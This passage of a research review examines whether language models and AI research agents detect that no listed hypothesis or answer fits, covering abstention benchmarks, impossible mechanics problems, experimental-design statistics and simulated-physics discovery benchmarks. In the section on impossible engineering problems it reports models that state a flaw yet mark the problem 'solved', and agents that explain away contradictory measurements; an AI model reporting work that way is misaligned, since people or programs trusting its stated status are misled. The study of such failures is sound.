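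The instructions affected the results more than the penalty did. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3 Flash only about the scoring, it picked a wrong option on 31% of the questions it could solve. The rate was similar, at 33%, when they told it to abstain if unsure, but fell to 9% when they told it to abstain if no option was valid. Doubling or halving the penalty had almost no effect. The model may have been sure of its calculation and not applied advice about uncertainty to the list of options. On a separate set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% in maths. Those questions also had fewer options, which may explain part of the difference.

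In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured both hits and false alarms. They took groups of five questions about one long passage and removed the right answers to two questions in each group. In one format, each question kept its own options and also offered "none of these". In the other, they pooled the options for all five questions and told the model it could answer "none". The models answered without extended reasoning.

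| | Hits / false alarms, printed option | d′ | Hits / false alarms, pool with permission | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% / 18% | 2.2 | 83% / 20% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% / 16% | 1.7 | 30% / 5% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% / 9% | 1.2 | 8% / 2% | 0.6 |

For the two weaker models, the printed option raised both rates, but hits rose much more than false alarms. It seems to have helped them distinguish lists that contain the answer from lists that don't, as well as making them more willing to answer "none". But choosing from the pool is also harder, because it contains the answers to other questions about the same passage, so the printed option may not explain the whole improvement. Qwen3-32B answered "none" to fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions in the pool, but to 48% of them when the option was printed.

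The weakest results come from the design closest to scientific work. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions about findings in Arctic research papers. Each had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". They also made an incomplete version of each question, which replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times.

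| | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.06 |

Astra abstained on 74% of the incomplete lists, but it also abstained on most of the complete ones, so the 74% doesn't measure how often it noticed that the answer was missing. Across all eight models, removing the answer raised the abstention rate by only about five percentage points, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's abstention rate rose from 0.2% to 2.1%, which gives a higher d′ than any in the table. But that d′ is based on about one abstention with complete lists and 12 with incomplete ones, so a second abstention on a complete list would change it considerably.

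These figures don't show that the models are bad at noticing missing answers in general. The models had no access to the papers and often didn't know the findings. Sol almost never abstained, yet its scores imply that it picked the right answer on only about 57% of the complete lists. A model that doesn't know the right answer can't be expected to notice that it isn't listed. Astra may have abstained when it was unsure, because when it did answer a complete list, it was right about nine times in ten. Language models also wrote the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues had no expert check them, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

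A scientist facing an open problem can't rely on memory either, and has to compare each listed hypothesis with the evidence. The Arctic questions gave the models no data for this comparison, so they show how models answer when they have neither memory nor evidence to rely on.

### Models that notice a problem and answer anyway

A model can notice that something is wrong without reporting it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was solvable and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. The prompts included no warning about this, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". These problems have no list of hypotheses, but they also test whether a model checks the question's assumptions.

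One problem described a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. One can calculate from the loads that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge showed this end 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then calculated the answer without the gauge reading and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the beam had stayed down.

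Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected version of the problem. An engineer could learn what had happened by reading the replies, but a program that read only the status would miss it.

Models rarely rejected solvable problems, except for gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 solvable problems and only 10 impossible ones. Each time, it gave the difficulty of calculating by hand as its reason. The other 13 models rejected impossible problems 279 times and named the actual flaw in 275 of those cases. Asking for a reason is a useful check because it can distinguish a detected flaw from a general refusal.

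When Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9, but the number of solvable problems it got right fell from 24 to 19. Scores also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in earlier runs but only 12 in a later one, and Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed in the meantime. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will flag an impossible problem.

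In a follow-up reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked Opus 5 directly whether a beam could carry a load. The model had rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams when it had to give a full answer, although it calculated the limits precisely when asked for them separately. When asked only whether new designs were feasible, it rejected every impossible one and accepted every possible one. The new designs included some that it accepted when asked for a full answer. Opus 5 could therefore make the judgement, but the way the task was set affected whether it acted on it.

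To test whether a model can recognize that no listed hypothesis fits, a researcher could ask it, "Does any of these fit the data?" Asking "Which of these explains the data?" would instead test whether the model uses that ability without being prompted. A research agent needs to pass both tests, since there may be nobody to ask it the first question.

### When the options are hypotheses about data

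The price of a shirt is either on a list or not, but a scientific hypothesis can fit the data well, badly or somewhere in between, so the tester has to decide how bad the best fit must be to justify saying that no listed hypothesis fits. The usual description of the task has no step for rejecting even the best hypothesis. For example, *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason towards explanations, divides the process into generating hypotheses and selecting the best one available.

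A hypothesis can also often be rescued by changing some other assumption, as Duhem argued about the particle theory of light. Fable 5.1 did something similar when it ignored the gauge. Real gauges fail, and an engineer might reasonably suspect the gauge before the theory of beams. Whether such a reply is a mistake depends on what the question allows.

Yang and Wang found this difficulty in their own beam problems. The beams had a stronger and a weaker section meeting at one support, and the problem didn't say which strength to use there, though standard theory uses the weaker one. Using the stronger one made 14 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set possible. Rounding in the stated numbers could also make a beam possible if it was only slightly beyond the limit. Yang and Wang then added a sentence about the support, but Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20 impossible beams. In 13 of the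 16 replies that didn't reject the beam, it stated that the load was too great, so the ambiguity did not explain most of the failures.

### How to write a hypothesis item with a definite answer

An item writer can deal with both difficulties by fixing the assumptions and the standard of fit in advance. Suppose a radioactive sample starts at an average of 1,000 counts a minute, and a one-minute count six hours later gives 489. Each listed hypothesis is a different half-life, the time the radioactivity takes to halve. Counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count.

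| Half-life | Expected count after six hours | Standard deviations between 489 and the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 125 | 33 |
| 3 hours | 250 | 15 |
| 4 hours | 354 | 7 |
| 6 hours | 500 | 0.5 |

A complete list could contain half-lives of 2, 3 and 6 hours, and the incomplete version could replace the true value, 6 hours, with 4. A model that picks the best option will choose 4 hours from the incomplete list, even though the data are seven standard deviations from what that half-life predicts.

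But someone could still rescue the four-hour half-life by supposing that 210 of the counts in each minute came from other radiation in the room, since it would then predict almost exactly 489. The item should therefore state that the sample contains a single substance, that the counter works correctly and that the background has already been subtracted. It should also define what counts as fitting, for example a result within three standard deviations of the prediction. This rule would exclude a true hypothesis by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the item writer simulates the data, they also know the true half-life.

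With other data, a false hypothesis might fit. If the true half-life were 4.5 hours, the expected count would be 397, only 2.3 standard deviations from the prediction for 4 hours. The second list would omit the true hypothesis, but a flag would usually be wrong because one of the listed hypotheses would fit. The score should therefore depend on the stated rule for fit, not on whether the truth is on the list. The scoring should also accept an answer that 4 hours fits but nearby values would too. The item writer could make the case clear by supplying counts from ten identical samples. The expected totals would then be 3,969 for 4.5 hours and 3,536 for 4 hours, more than seven standard deviations apart.

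Varying this distance on purpose would show how large a misfit must be before a model reports it, which a single hit rate does not show. Yang and Wang did this with beams. On one set, Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six beams that were 0.03% beyond the limit but all six that were 0.1% beyond it.

Someone other than the writer should then try to defend each wrong option. Bedi and colleagues began with 100 medical questions but used only 68 after a clinician checked whether "none of the other answers" was correct. Tam and colleagues give a biology example in which the answer is "a fetus". If a tester removes it, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice because it is the previous stage of development. For numerical problems, independent calculations can do part of this checking. Yang and Wang kept a mechanics problem only if two separate methods agreed to within one part in a million.

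Fixing all the assumptions makes an item fair but easier than real research, where scientists must also decide whether the theory or the instrument is wrong. A tester could add a second set of items that leave some assumptions open. On these, a model could either say that no listed hypothesis fits or defend one by naming the assumption it changed. In the example, "4 hours, if about 210 counts a minute are background" would be a good answer, but "4 hours" alone would not.

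## Choosing experiments that can expose a missing hypothesis

A system that compares hypotheses with given data can only notice a misfit that appears in those data. A research agent can also choose what to measure next. The usual advice is to run the experiment whose result the listed hypotheses disagree about most, because it will rule out the most hypotheses. This works well when the true hypothesis is on the list. But if all the listed hypotheses leave out the same thing, they may agree exactly where they are all wrong.

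Suppose seedlings grow to 14 cm in one greenhouse and only 10 cm in another. The first greenhouse gets twice as much water and twice as much fertiliser, so a gardener lists water and fertiliser as rival explanations. It is also five degrees warmer, which is the true cause but isn't on the list. The gardener could try four changes in the cooler greenhouse:

| Change | Height if water is the cause | Height if fertiliser is the cause | Actual height |
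|---|---|---|---|
| Double the water | 14 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Double the fertiliser | 10 cm | 14 cm | 10 cm |
| Double both | 14 cm | 14 cm | 10 cm |
| Heat by five degrees | 10 cm | 10 cm | 14 cm |

The two explanations predict different results only when the gardener doubles the water or the fertiliser alone. If the gardener doubles the water, the seedlings stay at 10 cm, which rules out water and leaves fertiliser. A gardener who follows the rule then stops and accepts a false explanation. Doubling water and fertiliser together, or heating the greenhouse, would have contradicted both explanations. The gardener could do the first without thinking of temperature.

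*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released before peer review, analyses this failure and proposes a remedy. It tests a trained search policy, a program that has learned from simulated examples which change to an equation to consider and which experiment to run. The results therefore show what a specialised method can achieve, but provide little evidence about how a general-purpose language model would design experiments.

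### When disagreement is enough

Some AI research systems already choose experiments for which competing hypotheses predict different results. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), language models propose several mechanisms, and the system next runs an experiment where the mechanisms' predictions differ most. The system found the right equation in 67.6% of tasks on NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws. The models propose new hypotheses in every round, so one missing at first can still appear later.

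Other systems depend more heavily on the initial list of hypotheses. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) have a language model propose diagrams of which variables affect which others. Their program then repeatedly asks the question whose answer should best distinguish between the diagrams. They prove that the program will probably find the true diagram quickly, but only if that diagram is one of the candidates.

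An experiment for which the listed theories make different predictions can also expose a missing hypothesis. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, studied choices between two products that several experts had rated. They gave their system one theory in which people follow the most reliable expert whose ratings differ between the products, and another in which people count the experts on each side. The simulated participants instead weighted each rating by the expert's reliability. The system designed an experiment to make the two theories disagree, and the choices fell between the predictions. It concluded that both the number of experts and their reliability mattered, and proposed the correct theory.

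This theory is well known in psychology, so it may have come from the language model's training data. The system also recovered some stranger strategies, though for two of them it needed 20 cycles of experiments instead of five to find theories that produced similar behaviour. Still, the missing theory here made a distinct prediction about the disputed choices, whereas in the greenhouse the true explanation and the fertiliser explanation predicted the same effect from extra water.

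### An error that the chosen experiment never reveals

Ma and colleagues prove that always choosing the experiment expected to give the most information about an unknown quantity can leave an error undetected forever. Their example has two possible experiments, which are like weighing an object on a kitchen scale and reading the scale when it is empty.

The readings vary by chance, with a standard deviation of σ. In the scientist's model, they average θ, the object's unknown weight, when the object is on the scale, and zero when the scale is empty. But the scale reads too high by Δ, so the readings average Δ when it is empty. The scientist can't detect this error from readings with the object on the scale, because an accurate scale would give the same readings for an object heavier by Δ.

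If the scientist's uncertainty about the weight has variance *v*, the expected information from one more weighing is

½ ln(1 + *v*/σ²).

If *v* and σ² both start at 1, the expected information from weighing the object is about 0.35 for the first weighing and 0.005 for the hundredth, and it keeps shrinking without reaching zero. The expected information from reading the empty scale is zero, because the model predicts the same average reading there whatever the object weighs. A scientist who follows the rule therefore weighs the object every time, and becomes more and more certain of a weight that is wrong by Δ, however large Δ is. Choosing by disagreement fails in the same way, since the predicted reading for the empty scale is zero for every candidate weight.

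*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) makes the general point that a design that looks highly informative under the assumed model can yield much less information in reality. Adding an unknown zero error to the model would solve the problem with the scale, but somebody would have to think of it. Occasionally choosing an experiment at random doesn't require anyone to suspect the error. If the scientist picks one of the two experiments at random in a tenth of the rounds, the chance of reading the empty scale at least once in 20 rounds is about 64%. Ma and colleagues also give exploration a weight of 0.1 in their policy.

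### An error that only two experiments together reveal

With the scale, one reading of the right kind could reveal a large error. Ma and colleagues also give a formula for a case in which neither of two experiments can reveal the error alone. Suppose a student timing a pendulum believes that ten swings take the same time whether they are small or wide, but doesn't know what that time is. In fact, ten small swings average 20.0 seconds and ten wide ones 20.4. The student's timings have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, so the gap is two standard deviations.

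A student who times only small swings will find that 20.0 seconds fits perfectly, and one who times only wide swings will find that 20.4 does. The belief that all swings take the same time fails only when it is tested on both small and wide swings.

To calculate how badly it fails, let *w* be the share of timings with wide swings, Δ the gap between the true averages, and θ the student's single estimate, measured from the small-swing average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two normal curves with the same standard deviation σ is the squared difference of their averages divided by 2σ². The average divergence over both kinds of timing is therefore

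*w* × (Δ − θ)²/2σ² + (1 − *w*) × θ²/2σ².

The student can choose the θ that makes this smallest, which is θ = *w*Δ. Substituting it gives

*w*(1 − *w*)²Δ²/2σ² + (1 − *w*)*w*²Δ²/2σ² = *w*(1 − *w*)Δ²/2σ².

When Δ = 2σ, this becomes 2*w*(1 − *w*), the formula Ma and colleagues give. It measures how far the truth is from the closest version of the student's belief.

| Share of wide swings | Best single estimate | Separation |
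|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.00 s | 0 |
| 10% | 20.04 s | 0.18 |
| 50% | 20.20 s | 0.50 |
| 100% | 20.40 s | 0 |

An equal mixture is best. But if the only aim with the scale is to expose the error, every reading should be taken with the scale empty, because no choice of weight can change the model's prediction there.

Ma and colleagues score possible experiments by how far the predicted results would be from the closest member of the current *model class*, a family of equations with adjustable numbers. One set of numbers has to fit all the experiments together. Statisticians have used a similar idea since the 1970s. A *T-optimal* design makes a rival model fit as badly as possible, even after the rival's numbers have been adjusted to give the best fit (*T-optimal designs for multi-factor polynomial regression models via a semidefinite relaxation method*, 2018).

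Such a score needs a prediction of what the experiment will show, and nobody knows the true model in advance. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* (2017) calls this the crucial problem in designing experiments to choose between models. Ma and colleagues address it by having their policy propose a specific change to the current equation, called an *edit*. The policy assumes the edit is correct and looks for an experiment whose result the unedited class could not explain. If the edit is a bad guess, the experiment may reveal nothing, but the decision to reject the class still depends on the actual observations.

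### Testing a whole class after every observation

To decide when the evidence against a class is strong enough, Ma and colleagues calculate this ratio after *n* observations:

*E* = [*q*₁(*y*₁) × *q*₂(*y*₂) × … × *q*ₙ(*y*ₙ)] / [the largest value, over all θ, of *p*_θ(*y*₁) × *p*_θ(*y*₂) × … × *p*_θ(*y*ₙ)]

The *y*'s are the observed results. Each *q* is the probability (or probability density, for continuous measurements) that an alternative prediction assigned to a result. The policy must fix that prediction before seeing the result, but it may use all the earlier ones. Each *p*_θ is the probability that one member of the current class assigns to the same result. The denominator uses the member that best fits all the results, chosen after they are known, which gives the current class an advantage over the alternative.

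In the earlier coin example, the class contains only the biases 0.5 and 0.6, and the alternative predicts heads with probability 0.9 on every toss. After 18 heads and 2 tails, the alternative gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. The best-fitting bias in the class, 0.6, gives it a probability of 0.6¹⁸ × 0.4², or about 0.000016. The ratio is about 92, and Ma and colleagues reject their first class when the ratio reaches 40, so they would reject this one.

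An ordinary significance test would not allow anyone to check so often. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every observation, and stops at the first rejection, will eventually reject a true hypothesis if they continue for long enough. The ratio avoids this because it behaves at worst like a fair bet when the class contains the truth. Suppose the true bias is 0.6. Each head multiplies the ratio of the alternative to the truth by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The average multiplier is

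0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.

This holds for any alternative whose probabilities add up to one, because the true probabilities cancel out. If many gamblers each start with one euro and play such a game, stopping if they reach 40 euros, their average wealth stays at one euro, so at most one in 40 can get there. Ville's inequality gives the exact form of this limit, however long the game lasts. The ratio *E* can't exceed the ratio for the true member, because its denominator is at least as large, so the chance that *E* ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5% if the class is right.

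If the policy rejects the first class and adopts another, it starts a new ratio with a threshold of 120. The threshold for the class after that is 240. The permitted error rates, 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, add up to no more than 5%.

This protection against false rejection doesn't depend on how good the alternative is, but the power to detect a false class does. If the alternative had started with all biases equally likely and been updated after each toss, the ratio after the same 20 tosses would have been only about 15. Power also depends on the choice of experiments. If the alternative predicts the pendulum correctly, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about the separation with each timing. The ratio would take about seven timings to reach 40 with an equal mixture of small and wide swings, but about 20 if only a tenth were wide. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, rejection took 12%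 to 28% longer than this kind of calculation predicts.

When the class was adequate, the test wrongly rejected it 2.1% of the time, within the permitted 2.5%. It rejected 93.9% of the inadequate classes that were easier to detect, typically after about 8 experiments, and 80.5% of those that differed only slightly from the truth, after about 16.

### From a straight line to a levelling curve

One of the cases that Ma and colleagues follow in detail involves *saturation*, in which a response rises steeply at first and then levels off. The policy begins with data from a narrow range, where a straight line fits almost as well as the true curve. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a drug's effect at dose *x* is really 100*x*/(10 + *x*), and a scientist fits a line through zero to the true effects at doses of 0.5 and 1:

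| Dose | True effect | Effect on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 4.59 |
| 1 | 9.09 | 9.18 |
| 2.6 | 20.63 | 23.86 |

If single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the scientist could hardly notice the difference at the two low doses. The policy instead treats saturation as a possible edit and searches for an experiment where it would matter. In the paper's example, it chooses a dose 2.6 times beyond the edge of the original range, where the drug's true effect is more than three units below the line.

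A line with a different slope could fit the new measurement. For example, a line that rises by 7.94 per unit of dose gives 20.63 at a dose of 2.6, but it no longer fits the low doses. As with the pendulum, the evidence comes from requiring one line to fit the whole range. In the example that Ma and colleagues describe, the ratio then passes 40, the policy adopts the saturation edit, and the new equation predicts a separate run that was not used to choose it.

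Choosing experiments on which the candidate hypotheses disagree might also have worked here. Lines with different slopes move further apart as the dose rises, so a scientist comparing them would also want to try a high dose. A missing hypothesis is harder to find this way when the candidates agree with each other under the conditions where the true hypothesis predicts something different.

### How much the method improved discovery

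Ma and colleagues tested the policy on 400 simulated systems that were not used to train it. Each test began with an equation that lacked something, such as an interaction between variables, an outside force, or an effect of the system's history. Every method could run up to 32 experiments and succeeded only if it recovered the exact structure of the true equation.

| Method | Recovered exactly | Experiments used |
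|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 |
| Choose by disagreement | 57.75% | 28.7 |
| Revise when prediction errors are large | 62.0% | 25.1 |
| LLM-ACES, a system guided by a language model | 73.5% | 24.9 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 76.25% | 23.8 |
| Fit a large fixed library of equations | 77.0% | 26.8 |
| Use the class test, but choose edits and experiments separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
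| Choose edits and experiments together | 89.5% | 18.7 |

The last method in the table beats choosing by disagreement by almost 32 percentage points, but the two differ in several ways. The comparison with the method just above it is more informative because both use the same test for rejecting a class. In that comparison, choosing the edit and the experiment together added 10 points (95% interval 6.5 to 13.75), so much of the advantage over disagreement seems to come from the other differences.

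Ma and colleagues changed parts of their method to see how each affected recovery. When they scored each experiment with its own best-fitting parameter values, instead of requiring one set to explain them all, recovery fell to 70.5%. This is the mistake of fitting the small and wide swings separately. When they used large prediction errors instead of the class test to trigger revisions, recovery fell to 62%, and the share of adequate classes revised unnecessarily rose from 1.9% to 6.8%.

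More experiments helped the disagreement rule only a little. With 64 experiments, it recovered 68% of the equations, fewer than the 76.5% that the full method recovered with 16.

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) seems to conflict with the poor result for evenly spread experiments. The study simulated groups of scientists who collected data, built theories and shared their findings. Scientists who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. Those who looked for disagreements between theories explained their own data better but the simulated world worse. Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress" in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), which announced the journal version of the study.

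The two studies set different tasks. In the simulations by Dubova and colleagues, scientists who followed a theory mostly collected new data close to an earlier observation, so they saw less of the world that their theories had to describe as a whole. Ma and colleagues asked for one exact equation from a small number of experiments, and their policy could deliberately choose experiments outside the range it had already explored. The results suggest that choosing experiments by theory is most useful when it leads to tests under conditions where every hypothesis on the list could fail. Including some random experiments is still an easy way to guard against omissions that no theory points to.

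### When no available edit is right

In the 400 main tests, the correct edit was always in the policy's vocabulary. Ma and colleagues therefore ran 200 more with mechanisms they had deliberately left out. These included sudden switches that depend on the system's state, and hysteresis, in which a system's response depends on how it reached its present state. The right response was to reject the current class, find that none of the edits worked, and report that the vocabulary was insufficient, which is a flag in the terms used earlier.

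| Method | Rejected the current class | Reported insufficiency | Endorsed a false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly, with a shared diagnostic test | 69% | 42% | 31% |
| LLM-ACES, with the same diagnostic test | 76% | 51% | 26% |
| Class test, edits and experiments chosen separately | 88% | 70% | 14% |
| Edits and experiments chosen together | 92.5% | 88% | 5.5% |

Rejecting a class is easier than recognising that every available replacement is also wrong. When the policy chose edits and experiments separately, it rejected 88% of the classes but reported insufficiency in only 70% of cases. Choosing them together nearly closed this gap. Perhaps an experiment designed to test a particular edit is also good at showing that the edit is false. Ma and colleagues did not include the plain disagreement rule in this comparison.

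Ma and colleagues also do not report a false-alarm rate to match the 88%, which would be how often the policy declared the vocabulary insufficient when it contained the right edit. The 2.1% is instead how often the test rejected an adequate class. The policy failed to recover 10.5% of the equations in the main tests, and some of those failures could have been false alarms by the policy.

### Limits of the evidence

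All these systems were simulations. The method also did better than the version with separate choices on two public collections of equations and in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of physical worlds, but those observations were also simulated. The policy could repeat experiments freely and took 64 measurements in each. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that expensive or irreversible experiments would be harder, as would systems that can be only partly observed.

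People also wrote the vocabulary of edits, which contained powers and products of variables, curves that level off, outside forces, delays, one hidden variable, and changes in how the instrument responds. The policy could combine up to three of these. It still recovered 79.2% of the equations when one kind of edit was available but had never appeared in its training, which is good evidence that it can use a kind of edit it wasn't trained on. But it cannot add new kinds of edit to the vocabulary, so after reporting that the vocabulary is insufficient, it has no way to supply the missing mechanism.

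The statistical guarantee also depends on the noise. In the main tests, the measurement errors were normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation. A model class includes an assumption about these errors, so if real errors are larger or less regular than assumed, the class is false even when its mechanism is right. The test may then reject the class, and the policy may add a mechanism to explain errors caused by a bad instrument.

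Some mechanisms also make the same predictions in every experiment the policy can run, so it cannot tell them apart. When Ma and colleagues built tasks where two equations were equivalent in this way, the policy recovered the exact one in 52% of cases, compared with 91% when only one equation was possible. It found one of the two equivalent equations in 96% of cases.

### A rule for grading a proposed experiment

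A test of experimental design needs a different grading standard if the true hypothesis may be missing from the list. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked ten language models to choose experiments that would identify a chemical reaction's mechanism from a list of 20. Graders scored each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on how directly it tested a difference between the candidates, and again on how precisely the model predicted the results. The true mechanism was always on the list, so an experiment could earn full marks even if it couldn't reveal that a mechanism was missing.

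When the list may be incomplete, a tester could ask three things about each proposal:

1. How likely is the experiment to give a result outside every listed prediction if the missing hypothesis is true?
2. What does it cost?
3. Did the system say in advance what such a result would mean?

A tester who removed the true hypothesis can calculate the answer to the first question. It isn't enough that a strange result is possible, because almost any instrument can give one. In the greenhouse, suppose the average height of a tray of seedlings varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and a result counts as outside a prediction if it is more than 1.5 cm away. With invented costs, the proposals compare like this:

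| Proposal | Chance of a result outside every prediction, if warmth is the cause | The same chance, if a listed explanation is true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the water | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5 euros |
| Double both in one tray | almost 100% | 0.3% | 10 euros |
| Double the water in one tray and the fertiliser in another | almost 100% | 0.5% | 10 euros |
| Heat the greenhouse | almost 100% | 0.3% | 200 euros |

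Doubling only the water is cheap but almost useless for exposing a missing hypothesis. The two-tray proposal is the best value because it also shows which explanation is right if the list is complete. It would lose this advantage if the tester graded each tray separately, so the tester should grade the plan as a whole. Heating the greenhouse costs much more, but its result would also point to the missing cause. The tester should credit that extra information separately, as part of supplying the missing hypothesis.

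Calculating the first answer is safer than asking a language model to judge the design. Kuroki and colleagues used language models as judges and compared some of the models' scores with scores from two researchers trained in chemistry. The comparison supported the models' scores for predictions, but its support for their scores on experimental design was less consistent.

The third question has to be answered before the result is known, because afterwards it is easy to adjust a listed explanation to fit. If the seedlings stay at 10 cm with twice the water and fertiliser, someone could say that the extra fertiliser damaged the roots. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that trained scientists habitually ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that current AI systems don't reliably do so. A tester should therefore record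 whether a system asks this without being prompted.

A scale from 0 to 2 would work here too. A system that says only "this will show whether water or fertiliser is the cause" gets 0. It gets 1 if it adds that some results would count against both, and 2 if it also names those results and says what it would do next. For example, it could say that if both trays stay below 11.5 cm, it will check the roots for damage, and if the roots are healthy, it will reject both explanations and look for other differences between the greenhouses.

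## How AI agents perform in worlds with unlisted mechanisms

The policy that Ma and colleagues trained could only combine kinds of edit that people had defined in advance. A general-purpose language model can propose any law it can express in words or code, and several benchmarks from 2026 test how agents use this freedom. In these benchmarks, an agent experiments on a simulated world without being told its mechanism, then has to explain how the world works. The agent gets no list of hypotheses, so it succeeds only if it comes up with the right one itself.

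### Twenty-two invented worlds

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduces 22 small worlds in which particles move under unusual laws. Eleven of the worlds are public and the rest are private. In each of up to 16 rounds, an agent places particles in a world, chooses their starting speeds and sometimes their charges, and decides when to measure them. The measurements contain small random errors. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data. It learns from the opening prompt that physics may differ from ours, but not how.

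| World | What the agent knows about | What it has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Yukawa | two particles | their attraction fades exponentially with distance |
| Oscillator | two particles | attraction turns into repulsion and back at regular intervals |
| Extra dimensions | two particles | a small extra dimension makes the force fall off faster at short range than at long range |
| Ether | a heavy central particle, 20 orbiting ones and 5 probes | space itself pushes things steadily in one direction |
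| Three species | 30 fixed particles and 5 probes | the 30 belong to three types, one of which repels |
| Dark matter | 20 visible particles and 5 probes | ten invisible particles also act on the probes |

At the end, the agent submits a program that predicts how particles move and a short written explanation. Wiemann and colleagues score the two separately. They run the program on new particles and calculate its prediction error, which is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions divided by the variance of the true positions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a marking scheme written by people, and the researchers convert that score to a scale from 0 to 1. An attempt passes if the prediction error is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 0.9.

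They tested 11 models, including these four:

| | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Four of the other models never passed a world. The last column counts a world as passed if at least one of five attempts succeeds. This standard is generous, because a scientist with five different laws would still have to find out which was right.

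Some agents found the right law but still failed. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly in four of five attempts, but those four programs went wrong on a test particle that flew straight through the source, where the force becomes enormous. The pass rates therefore somewhat understate how often the models found the law.

### Hidden particles and hidden dimensions

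The two best models did worst in worlds that contained something they could not see. In the dark-matter world, neither model proposed invisible particles in any of its five attempts. Opus 4.7 explained the extra force by making the visible particles pull harder. GPT-5.5 replaced their pull with other mechanisms, such as a general force towards the centre. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

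The missing hypothesis is a familiar one. Astronomers have inferred dark matter from unexplained motion for decades, and any current model can describe how they did it. In terms of the degrees of absence described earlier, these agents only had to apply an existing idea in a new place. They had evidence against their own laws, and in at least one attempt they noticed it but explained it away.

The three-species world shows how the choice of experiment can hide such evidence. The three types of particle have strengths of +1, +3 and −2, where a minus sign means repulsion. From far away, ten of each would pull roughly like 30 identical particles with a strength of 2/3, so a law with a single strength fits distant probes quite well. All ten attempts by the two models ended with such a law. Neither model released a probe close to a single isolated particle, which would have measured that particle's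 strength directly. In two attempts, Opus 4.7 worked out different strengths for different particles but discarded the result as *overfitting*, or fitting a law to accidents in the data.

In the extra-dimensions world, an agent that measures over a narrow range of distances will find a simple law that fits that range. The open model gpt-oss-120b submitted an inverse-square force law for all distances and added a friction term, though the world has no friction.

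Wiemann and colleagues also looked for the main cause of each failure by the two best models on the public worlds. They counted only attempts whose predictions were too inaccurate. GPT-5.5 had not considered the right kind of law in 9 of its 20 failures, and Opus 4.7 had not in 6 of its 30. Opus 4.7 more often designed experiments that measured only what its leading hypothesis predicted (8 failures, compared with 1 for GPT-5.5). In a second classification, Opus 4.7 had received or produced a contradiction and not acted on it in 8 failures, and GPT-5.5 in 2. These counts are rough, because Opus 4.7 read the records and assigned the causes, and many failures had more than one cause.

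### Good predictions from an early law

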